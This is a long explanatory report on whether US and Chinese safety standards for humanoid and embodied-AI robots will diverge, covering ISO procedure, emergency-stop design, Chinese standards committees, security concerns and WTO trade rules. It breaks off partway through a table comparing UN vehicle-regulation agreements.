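# Will safety standards for embodied AI split between the United States and China?

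## How robot safety standards are written, tested and enforced

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid, a four-legged inspection robot or a self-driving warehouse cart. Humanoids, which have a human-like torso and arms and usually walk on two legs, have begun to enter factories, shops and homes, but committees of engineers and officials are still writing the rules for how they must behave around people. Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoids and American companies are their main rivals, so it matters a good deal that the two countries may not settle on the same safety requirements or accept each other's tests.

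The humanoid robot industry is small but growing fast. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026), makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, as reported in Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026), bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the first-half total, and the top five makers, all Chinese, shipped 86%. CGTN (2026) cited a Chinese vice minister's figure of more than 330 humanoid products released in China in 2025. Estimates of China's share of world shipments vary widely. GDN Online (2026) reported over 97%, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Two articles using data from another firm, IDC, gave different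 figures: 95% in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The lower figure may count robots delivered inside China, and the higher one Chinese-made robots delivered anywhere. Estimates of total shipments also differ. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reported a Chinese industry committee's count for China alone that is far above the other firms' worldwide counts.

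### From design to legal sale

A standard is a published technical document that nobody has to follow unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. A technical regulation is a product requirement that the law makes compulsory. Conformity assessment is showing that a product meets a requirement, through testing, inspection or certification. For example, a committee of engineers may write a standard requiring a robot to stop within half a meter when someone steps in front of it. A ministry may then turn that requirement into a technical regulation. A laboratory does conformity assessment when it sends a dummy across the robot's path and measures the stopping distance.

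A company in Ohio might design a humanoid robot, 1.7 meters tall and weighing 70 kilograms, to carry boxes in warehouses. Its engineers would first list the hazards, such as crushed fingers, a battery fire or a fall, and then look for a standard that covers each one. These first steps are the same whichever country the robot is for.

In the United States, no federal agency approves a robot's mechanical safety before sale. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does have to authorize equipment with a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth transmitter. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the agency moved in July 2026 to shut out new foreign-made humanoids, so these would now be refused authorization. Electrical equipment for workplaces also generally needs approval from a laboratory recognized by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.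 Beyond these requirements, the pressure to follow a safety standard comes from customers, insurers and courts. A warehouse owner has a legal duty to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards, and will probably write a standard into the purchase contract. If the robot injures someone, a jury may hear whether its maker followed that standard. For household robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall after they are sold.

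China's government can require products to meet safety standards before they are sold. Chinese national standards carry the prefix GB when they are mandatory and GB/T when they are recommended, and Chinese law forbids companies to make, import or sell a product that fails a mandatory one. The Ohio company would need type approval for the radio, and compulsory certification (the CCC mark) for the robot or any component that regulators have listed in an official catalogue. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to CCTV.com's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has also invited comments on a plan to write nine mandatory ones, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). China and the United States could therefore adopt the same safety text but give it very different legal force.

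### How ISO writes a robot standard

Many of the robot safety standards used around the world come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies with one member per country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China represents China. An ISO committee, ISO/TC 299, covers all of robotics except toys and military uses. ISO lists 33 participating members, 10 observers, 34 published standards and 23 standards in development for the committee, whose secretariat is in Sweden. ISO requires participating members to vote on the committee's drafts and allows other national bodies to vote.

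Working groups of experts, most of them nominated by the national bodies, draft the standards. One group covers the safety of industrial robots, another covers the safety of service robots, and a recent one works on humanoid datasets. Working Group 12 is writing ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that must balance to stay upright. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part, manufacturers and safety engineers debate the draft language in detail at meetings that last several days, and smaller subgroups settle open questions between meetings.

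ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish the procedure in a shared rule book, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). For a committee as large as ISO/TC 299, the stages are as follows.

| Stage | Document | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it, and at least five of them commit experts | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
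| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts agree on a text | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | All national bodies vote again, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
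| Publication | International Standard | ISO corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes can skip the approval stage. Consensus at the committee stage means that no important group with an interest in the standard maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. Objectors have a right to be heard, but they cannot veto the draft.

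To pass either of the two late ballots, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favor and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes submitted without technical comments. If all 33 participating members of ISO/TC 299 voted and nobody else did, nine votes against (27%) would defeat a draft, even though the 24 votes in favor would exceed the required two-thirds. To block a robot standard, the United States or China would therefore need at least eight other members to vote with it.

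ISO cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year. If the experts cannot agree in time, the committee may instead publish a Technical Specification, which ranks below an International Standard and needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting, with no wider ballot. ISO's directives allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided that neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. ISO could therefore publish both an American and a Chinese specification for the same robot problem.

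Countries don't have to adopt a standard when ISO publishes it. ISO's members have the right to republish its texts as national standards, and a national body may adopt a text unchanged. The German body, DIN, already has the balancing-robot standard on its program as DIN EN ISO 25785-1. A national body may also adopt the text with changes. For example, a country might keep every clause except the fall test and substitute a harsher one. A manufacturer would then have to read the list of deviations before relying on the standard's number.

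A country may also write its own standard from scratch, sometimes for a use that the general standards do not cover. In June 2026 China's industry ministry proposed standards for humanoids in electrical substations and home-appliance factories. *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (Zhou, 2026) reports that wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points in a substation, and that the lack of a standard was holding back the walking robots that could.

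### Why the older standards do not fit

None of ISO's existing robot safety standards fully covers a walking humanoid in a warehouse. The proposal for the new balancing-robot standard, on the website of the British standards body BSI, lists the gaps. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers the robot and its installation but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that balance. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. A newer ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing machines.

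Existing robot safety standards were written with static, isolated machines in mind. A conventional industrial arm is bolted to the floor, often behind a fence with a gate that stops the arm when opened. Its reach is fixed, so an engineer can draw the danger zone on the floor plan, and its program repeats the same path all day. A humanoid can walk out of any such zone, and may choose its next movement from what its cameras see. Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM International, who led a study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE, makes this case in a set of slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. He identifies loss of balance as the number one safety concern for humanoids. He proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology work out how to measure stability, while ISO and ANSI set rules for what a robot must do when it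 starts to lose its balance. That division is sensible, though it means that the measurement methods and the rules would come from different bodies.

ISO's stated scope also limits ISO 25785-1 to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so the standard will not cover most robots that work among the public. Manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for just 18% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Yicai reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in theme parks, shops and other public places.

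### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Industrial robots have an emergency stop, usually a red button. Machine safety distinguishes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and Category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. Category 0 works well for an arm on a pedestal because brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays roughly where it was. An inspector can verify this in an afternoon by pressing the button and measuring how far the arm travels.

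If someone presses an emergency stop button that cuts power to a 70-kilogram humanoid in mid-stride, the robot will fall. Its weight has already moved past the foot on the ground, and without power it can't take the next step to catch itself. *Beyond the Collision*, an article from an industry supplier in Machine Design, points out that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

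A robot tipping over from upright can be roughly modeled as a stiff, uniform pole of length L and mass m. The potential energy it loses, mgL/2, becomes rotational energy, ½(mL²/3)ω², so the top of the pole hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), regardless of mass. For a height of 1.7 meters, that is about 7 meters per second, or 25 kilometers per hour. If the robot's mass is 70 kilograms, the fall releases about 580 joules. A real robot folds at the knees and hips, so its head would usually land more slowly, but it is harder to predict where the robot will end up. The person who pressed the stop button is the most likely to be close enough to be hit.

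Designers have tried gentler ways to stop legged robots. Rainbow Robotics' manual for one such robot, *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, describes a button that switches all joints to high damping. The legs then resist motion but take no commands, and the robot may sink to the ground. This softens the collapse but doesn't steer it away from people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a different approach, an Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner. Kneeling brings the robot's weight closer to the ground before anyone is close enough to be hit, but it takes time and floor space and may be impossible on a staircase.

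Most humanoids run one fixed maneuver on an emergency stop, without checking whether it can work from their current position. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes adding that check. It treats the stop as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the robot must come to rest while avoiding states defined as failures. One trained network carries out the stop, and others estimate from the robot's current motion whether it will succeed. If success looks unlikely, the robot switches to damping instead.

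A legged robot needs working motors, sensors and software to kneel or step to a halt when something has already gone wrong, whereas a bolted arm can stop without them. This is the main difference from the older standards, and it means a committee must decide what the safe state is, which it never had to do for arms.

### Certifying a learned controller

Humanoid robots often balance using a learned policy, a neural network that engineers train largely in simulation to turn sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. In conventional safety engineering, reviewers check software against a specification, line by line if necessary. They cannot check a neural network this way because it consists of millions of numerical weights rather than readable instructions.

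Showing safety by testing instead would take millions of hours of operation. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to reach a reliability grade called performance level d, at which dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. If failures arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million hours, a tester needs that chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about three million hours without a failure. One robot would need some 340 years. A thousand robots running day and night could finish in about four months, but the result would hold only for that version of the software and the kinds of surroundings the robots had met, so retraining the network would, strictly, mean starting the count again. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele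 Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker, said that good average performance does not make a machine "safe in the worst case".

Engineers usually get around the problem by leaving the network uncertified and placing a small conventional controller above it, which monitors speed and distance and takes over when a limit is crossed. The controller can make a wheeled cart safe by braking, but on a walking robot it would also have to keep the machine upright, which is the task that required a network in the first place. Research has given the committees only modest help so far. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer dealt with standardization, and the key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

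### Where a split can happen

Fragmentation here means divergence at one or more of three levels: the requirements themselves, the recognition of tests, and market access.

Requirements could diverge over what counts as a safe state. Suppose Chinese rules required a humanoid to kneel under power when someone hits the emergency stop, while the standard in American purchase contracts required the motors to lose power immediately. No single stop function could satisfy both, so the Ohio company would have to build two versions of its robot, or at least of its safety system, and prove each one separately.

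Even if the United States and China have identical requirements, each may not accept the other's test results. If both adopted the same fall test but accepted reports only from their own laboratories, the company would pay for the test in Ohio, then ship robots to China and pay for it again. Governments can remove that duplication with a mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts the other's test results or certificates.

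A country can close its market to foreign robots regardless of how they perform in safety tests. The FCC's decision of July 2026, for example, would keep a new Chinese humanoid out of the United States even if American laboratories had certified that it met every safety standard in this section. A country can also leave its market open to foreign robots but require each of them to pass a test that no other country uses.

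## The case that American and Chinese standards will split

The forecast of a split rests more on politics than on engineering. American officials and analysts supply most of its premises and Chinese planners supply the rest, but few of them draw the conclusion outright. Joined together, their claims make this argument:

1. Countries and companies gain commercially and strategically from writing a standard, so both governments want their own side to be the author.
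2. Ministries plan China's standards, while private bodies write most American ones, so the two systems tend to produce different texts.
3. Each home market may be large enough to sustain its own set of standards, so neither country has to give way.
4. Each government distrusts the other on security grounds and will hesitate to adopt a text that the other side shaped.

If all four claims are true, the two countries' safety requirements would diverge, not only their rules on whose tests to accept or whose robots to let in.

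### What the author of a standard gains

Thompson and Montgomery (2021), in *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies*, argued that standards give first-mover advantages to the companies that propose them and economic benefits to their countries. Touch sensors show how this could work for robots. Chen Zishuai of the *Global Times* reported a talk in February 2026 by Peng Zhihui, co-founder of AgiBot. Peng had found that nearly 80% of the factory tasks that people do well and conventional automation does badly depend on touch, and blamed the lack of a standard tactile-sensor technology. If a committee chose the type of sensor that AgiBot already uses, AgiBot could carry on as before, while a rival would have to redesign its robot's hands, retrain its software on the new sensors' readings and perhaps pay to license a patent.

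Companies usually have less to gain from safety standards than from other standards, because a safety standard can set a limit, such as a maximum stopping distance, without dictating the design. But a safety standard can still favor some companies. For example, a rule that every humanoid must kneel when someone presses its stop button would give an advantage to companies whose robots already do.

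Standards give a country a strategic advantage by helping its industry develop faster. According to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), common interfaces and tests make it easier to coordinate a fragmented industry, so "standards become an industrial accelerator". American officials also see robotics as a contest between states. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that "the coming arms race is robots", according to Herald Business' *Lutnick orders security probe of Chinese robots backed by state subsidies*.

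### Ministries and private committees

China sets numerical targets for standards. In *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other agencies called for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026, and for more than 1,000 companies to promote and apply them. The guidelines covered embodied AI. In August 2026, MIIT proposed a target of at least 100 key standards for humanoids alone by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

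No American agency sets a comparable target. Trade associations and other private organizations write most US standards, and ANSI accredits many of those organizations. A bill before Congress, the *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2026), would have federal law describe voluntary standards developed through a private-sector-led process as "the cornerstone of the United States standardization system". Congressional staff noted in a briefing for the House Science Committee's April hearing, *Robots Made in America* (2026), that the country has no national robotics strategy. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body that publishes the American standard for industrial robots, attributes China's lead to "a national strategy that goes back more than a decade", but thinks the two countries could still work together (Zhang, 2026, *China leading in global robotics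 race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*).

The two systems could diverge without anyone intending it. A Chinese committee with a 2028 target may publish a standard before ISO finishes its draft on the same hazard. Chinese factories would then build to the Chinese standard, and every robot they shipped would make a later change more expensive. Meanwhile, American buyers would wait for the ISO standard and write it into their contracts.

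### The committee for humanoids

MIIT's committee on humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, MIIT/TC08, is the center of China's standards effort. The ministry proposed 65 members in November 2025, according to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025), and founded the committee with 76 members on 26 December. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2025) names its leaders.

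| Position | Name | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Xie Shaofeng | MIIT, as chief engineer |
| Deputy chairman and secretary-general | Liang Jing | Chinese Institute of Electronics |
| Deputy chairman | Jiang Lei | Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), a state-owned innovation center |
| Deputy chairman | Xiong Youjun | Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, also state-owned |
| Deputy chairman | Wang Xingxing | Unitree, as founder |
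| Deputy chairman | Peng Zhihui | AgiBot, as co-founder |

Unitree and AgiBot, which dominate world shipments of humanoid robots, hold two of the five deputy chairs on the Chinese industry ministry's technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, found in *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that more than half of the committee's members come from companies, all of which are Chinese-owned. Tesla, which is developing a humanoid and builds cars in Shanghai, has no seat.

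The committee writes standards for the whole industry, from joints and sensors to applications, and one of its six working groups deals with safety. In February 2026 the committee published an overall plan, to which more than 120 organizations contributed, and a first list of 52 standards to write, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*.

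Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in the committee's secretariat, described its aims in an interview with Yang (2026) of *China Electronics News*. The committee wants common hardware interfaces, data formats and safety requirements, so that companies can divide up the work instead of each building everything. It is speeding up mandatory standards on product safety, algorithm ethics and data privacy, and wants to make built-in safety a condition of market access. Yin also spoke of taking the "Chinese solution" abroad and reshaping global competition in humanoids. Much of this is ordinary industrial policy, but it gives a ministry-led committee influence over which robots may be sold in China.

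### Could each market support its own standards?

No named analyst makes the home-market argument in full, but Chinese policy contains much of it. In its 2023 guiding opinions on humanoid robots, MIIT planned to exploit the country's complete range of manufacturing industries, its huge market and its "whole-nation system", meaning the state's ability to concentrate resources on a goal. By July 2026 Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world total, according to Xinhua. The government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of the year.

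The cost of meeting a separate standard is largely fixed, so the fewer robots a company sells, the more it adds to the cost of each. If a safety system for one country costs $5 million to design and certify, it adds $500 per robot when a company sells 10,000 there, but $5,000 when it sells 1,000. In the first half of 2026, all makers other than the five largest Chinese ones, including every American maker, shipped only about 3,100 humanoids combined.

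China could therefore sustain its own standards more easily than the United States. The research firm IDC estimates that Washington's curbs on foreign robots could cut US humanoid revenue by 58% as companies lose access to China (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). If that is roughly right, American makers would need customers in other countries to spread the cost, and those countries might not want a purely American standard.

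China's humanoid makers depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, although they are quickly finding domestic suppliers for other hardware, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. This gives them a reason to stay compatible with American computing tools, but it has little effect on safety rules for how a robot must stop or fall.

### Military-civil fusion and distrust

China's policy of military-civil fusion promotes the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that MIIT/TC08 serves this policy. Cheung calls the committee "a strategic coordination mechanism, not a neutral technical forum", and makes the case from its membership:

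- One member works at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, which supplies the military with electronic warfare and command systems.
- Three come from universities in the group known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, which do extensive military research.
- SenseTime, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile, all of which the US government has restricted or listed as tied to China's military, have seats.
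- One member leads standards work at an academy that promotes Chinese cryptography in industry.

Cheung infers from the cryptography expert's seat that Chinese humanoids will have to use domestic encryption, which would limit their ability to work with foreign systems and might give regulators access to the robots. This is the most direct argument by a named analyst that Chinese humanoid standards will be incompatible with foreign ones.

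Cheung's facts about membership hold up well. Cheung worked from the proposed list of 65, but the final list keeps all of these members and adds one from Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons. The inference from who is on the committee to what its standards will contain is weaker. Cheung cites no draft that requires domestic encryption, and most of the committee's company members make robots, cars, appliances or telecom equipment for civilian customers. Cheung also places a disaster-research institute on the committee under the paramilitary People's Armed Police, but it belongs to the civilian Ministry of Emergency Management. MIIT's founding plan for the committee lists security patrols, disaster rescue, logistics and home care among the uses to cover, but no military uses. Defense money supports civilian robotics in the United States too. The Pentagon funds the Advanced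 Robotics for Manufacturing Institute, which has more than 450 members from industry, universities and government, according to the House Science Committee.

Military involvement would not by itself make the safety clauses incompatible, since a robot that carries ammunition can pass the same fall test as one that carries parcels. But Cheung's argument can affect American policy even if it is wrong about the clauses. Walberg (2026), a Republican congressman, wrote to Lutnick about AgiBot in July 2026 and cited military-civil fusion and China's intelligence laws as reasons to fear Chinese technology. The FCC decided against foreign-made humanoids the same month, also on security grounds.

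Distrusting a robot is different from distrusting a standard. A robot may contain hidden software, but anyone can read a fall test and try it in a laboratory to see whether it works. An American committee could copy a good Chinese test without any risk of spying.

Distrust matters more when a standard would require robots to connect to an outside system. MIIT/TC08 led the creation of a platform that gives each humanoid an identity and tracks it from development to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). *China Electronics News* reported that the platform had issued identities to more than 28,000 robots by August. American officials seem very unlikely to accept a standard that ties robots in American warehouses to such a platform. The security argument is therefore much stronger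 for a split over encryption, identity and data than for one over balance and stopping.

### Planned standards can still be shared

State planning determines who decides on a standard and how soon, but not what the standard requires. A ministry could meet a target of 100 standards by translating 100 ISO documents. The planning is also less unified than the targets suggest. Another Chinese committee, which mirrors the international committee on AI, is drafting its own standards for embodied AI, and SESEC expects MIIT/TC08 to add to the competition among these bodies. However, the two committees share an official, Sun Chuanxing, whose role includes helping with international coordination.

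Chinese policy also repeatedly calls for international standards. The 2024 AI guidelines set a goal for China to help write at least 20 of them. MIIT/TC08's founding plan includes following the work of international bodies and learning from foreign practice. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed dialogue among national standards bodies, work through ISO and its sister organizations, and more interoperable standards, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Chinese organizers of an international standard for humanoid data have already brought in experts from 12 countries and regions, including the United States, according to the Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026).

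American policy is more openly hostile, but it also aims to prevail within the international standards bodies. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published three days before China's plan, the White House proposed exporting American AI, including its standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and proposed using the American position in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", which requires staying in them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a congressional commission on China recommended in 2025 that the Commerce Department lead international standards for autonomous systems, including humanoids. In the same recommendation, the commission called for wider export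 controls on these technologies.

The Utilize Standards for All Act would pay up to half the cost of hosting standards meetings in the United States. A House committee approved the bill in July 2026, according to AIP's *Utilize Standards for All (USA) Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's summary, *H.R. 9326, USA Act*, presents the bill as a way to ensure that American companies and "not foreign competitors" shape the rules. ITIF's *Warner-Blackburn Bill to Maintain US Leadership in Technical Standards* (2024), on an earlier bill, had warned against letting security concerns about China imperil American leadership in standards.

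These replies seriously weaken the claim that planning leads to a split, but the two governments are still rivals. Both say they want international standards, and both want to lead them. Neither can pass or block a text alone at ISO, so each would have to accept some drafts it did not write. Yin told Yang that the committee hopes to turn Chinese solutions into "international consensus", and in the same interview described plans for mandatory standards and safety conditions on market access in China. If ISO rejected a Chinese proposal, the ministry could still seek to make it compulsory in China.

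## The case that both countries will keep to shared international standards

The case for convergence starts with physics, since a 70-kilogram humanoid hits the floor just as hard in Ohio as in Shenzhen. A company that exports would also rather build one safety system than two. World trade law requires governments to start from international standards where they exist, and American and Chinese engineers already draft such standards together. If this is right, each country has good reason to use the ISO text rather than write its own, even while the two governments compete over who leads.

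### Common hazards and the wish for one design

ISO lists five working groups of ISO/TC 299 with "safety" in their names, and another that works on biomechanical data for physical contact between people and robots. These data can show, for example, how much force a hand can take before it hurts. If American and Chinese experts disagree about that limit, they can measure it, so their disagreement is much easier to settle than one over who should lead the robot industry.

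People who develop these standards tend to describe the work as a shared technical problem. Novanta emphasizes that experts from around the world are developing the standard for balancing robots. Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, reported that 40 to 50 international experts attended one working group meeting in Barcelona.

The commercial argument is easiest to find among carmakers and the engineers who work with them. Differences between national rules on self-driving cars had worried manufacturers, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, said in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that fragmented approaches had caused confusion and extra work for developers.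 A humanoid maker selling in both countries would face the same extra work if their standards differed.

The physics of a falling robot is the same in both countries, which removes one excuse for separate rules, since neither country can plausibly argue that its people or floors need different ones. But agreement about the hazard doesn't guarantee agreement about the remedy. Two committees could accept the same figures for a fall and still require the robot to stop in different ways.

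### What world trade law requires

Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) took effect on 1 January 1995. The TBT Agreement aims to ensure that regulations, standards, testing and certification "do not create unnecessary obstacles to trade", according to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014).

The duty that matters most for robots is in Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. When a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, it must use that standard or its relevant parts as a basis. There is an exception where the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of meeting a legitimate objective, for instance because of a country's climate or geography. If a regulation serves an objective such as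 safety and follows the international standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that complains has to prove otherwise.

In 2002, Peru won a WTO case on the duty to base regulations on international standards. European rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, while an international food standard let sellers use it for other species with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe had failed to use the standard as a basis for its rules. It also required the complaining country to show that the international standard would achieve the regulation's aims, and it applied the duty to regulations already in force. A ministry that regulates robots before ISO finishes its standard might therefore have to revise its rule later.

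Article 2.9 requires a government to notify other members through the WTO when it plans a regulation that could significantly affect trade and that either departs from the international standard or covers something that has no such standard. The government must do this while it can still change the text, allow time for comments (normally 60 days), and take those comments into account. If an urgent safety or national security problem arises, it may adopt the regulation first and notify afterwards.

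National security also gives governments some freedom over what their regulations require. The TBT text annexed to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* lists "national security requirements" among the legitimate objectives for a technical regulation, though the regulation must not restrict trade more than the objective requires. The WTO's general rules on goods contain a separate and broader exception for essential security interests. When panels rejected that defense for American steel and aluminum tariffs in 2022, the United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge a member's security and appealed.

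The Appellate Body has not heard that appeal because it lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. China has joined other members in a substitute appeal system, but the United States has not.

These duties now bind to very different degrees:

- The duty to notify works best, because it costs little. Members file thousands of notices a year, and foreign companies get an early look at the drafts.
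- The duty to use international standards still shapes how ministries write rules and gives other governments a legal ground for objecting, but a determined government can ignore it without facing a final ruling.
- The limits on security measures restrain the United States very little, since it denies that anyone else may judge them.

The treaty also affects the two countries unequally. China's nine planned mandatory standards for humanoids would be technical regulations, so the treaty's full duties would apply to them. The United States has no federal regulation on how a humanoid must stop or fall, and the treaty does not cover a warehouse owner who writes a standard into a purchase contract. Under a code annexed to the treaty, standards bodies are supposed to base voluntary standards on international ones, but this obligation is weaker than the one on governments. Trade law makes it more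 awkward for China to depart from an ISO standard once it is finished, but ISO 25785-1, the balancing-robot standard that would matter most, is still a draft, and China could finish its own standards first.

### A Chinese-led project at ISO

The draft standard ISO 26264-1 is an example of joint work led by China. It covers humanoid robot datasets, which are the recordings of video, movement and force that engineers use to train and test robots. The Pudong government says that China launched the project, with the state-backed humanoid innovation center in Shanghai playing a large part, and that the working group has 58 experts, including some from the United States. The group's chair and the project leader, who is responsible for the draft, both work at a Beijing research company for industrial automation.

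The project has moved quickly, completing its preparatory stage in less than six months. A British consultation on the proposal closed on 3 December 2025, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a notice from the MTA, a manufacturing trade association. DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026) gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the project and names a German group set up to follow it. DPS, the Albanian standards body, recorded in its *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026) that the project had reached the committee stage by 30 June. The enquiry vote is still to come.

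The text sets general requirements for a dataset from planning to disposal, including quality, security and privacy. It applies to industrial, service and medical humanoids, whether they walk or roll. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, who include the convenor and the project leader, explain why they think the industry needs it. Companies describe their robots, sensors and tasks in different ways, so a recording made on one robot may mean little to the owner of another. Each company then pays to collect similar data again. Liu and colleagues propose that every dataset carry three things:

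- a description of each recorded episode: which robot acted, where, on what task and with what result;
- a record of how its clocks, cameras and joint sensors line up in time and space;
- a history of where the data came from, how people processed it and what its known limits are.

The timing record matters for safety. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2 meters per second and the robot's clocks are uncertain by 100 milliseconds, an investigator cannot determine the distance between them to better than 0.2 meters, which may be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

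ISO 26264-1 is a data standard, so it doesn't define a safe stop. But Liu and colleagues plan further parts, including one on locomotion that would cover terrain, foot contact, disturbances, falls and recovery. If American and Chinese laboratories recorded falls the same way, they could compare results even if they set different pass marks. The project is good evidence that experts from both countries will still work on a humanoid standard under Chinese leadership. It is weaker evidence that they will cooperate on safety requirements, because those can force a company to redesign its robot, not just relabel its data files.

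### The Shanghai guidelines

China is also building international agreement outside ISO. On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, a group of institutions began drafting the Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) lists the group as the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, the British standards body BSI, the Russian Academy of Sciences and industry partners. The planned topics include perception, autonomous planning, cooperation among machines, interaction with people, and functional safety, meaning the reliability of the systems that keep a machine safe.

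American delegates attended the forum, but SESEC names no American organization among those that launched the guidelines. Microsoft's Chinese arm joined a separate program on trustworthy AI that began at the same event. Participants also agreed to explore ways to recognize each other's tests and evaluations.

BSI's participation shows that a major Western standards body is willing to write robot guidance with Chinese institutions. The guidelines are much weaker evidence that the United States will keep to shared standards. ISO's members will not vote on them, and without an American partner they could become a second international text that the United States did not help write. They would help convergence mainly if BSI and its Chinese partners later brought the content to ISO.

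### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a test of this forecast, because they are also heavy machines that AI moves among people. In June 2026, the United States and China voted for the same safety rules for these cars at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva that adopts technical rules for new vehicles under two separate agreements.

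| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What its members adopt | UN Regulations | Global technical regulations |
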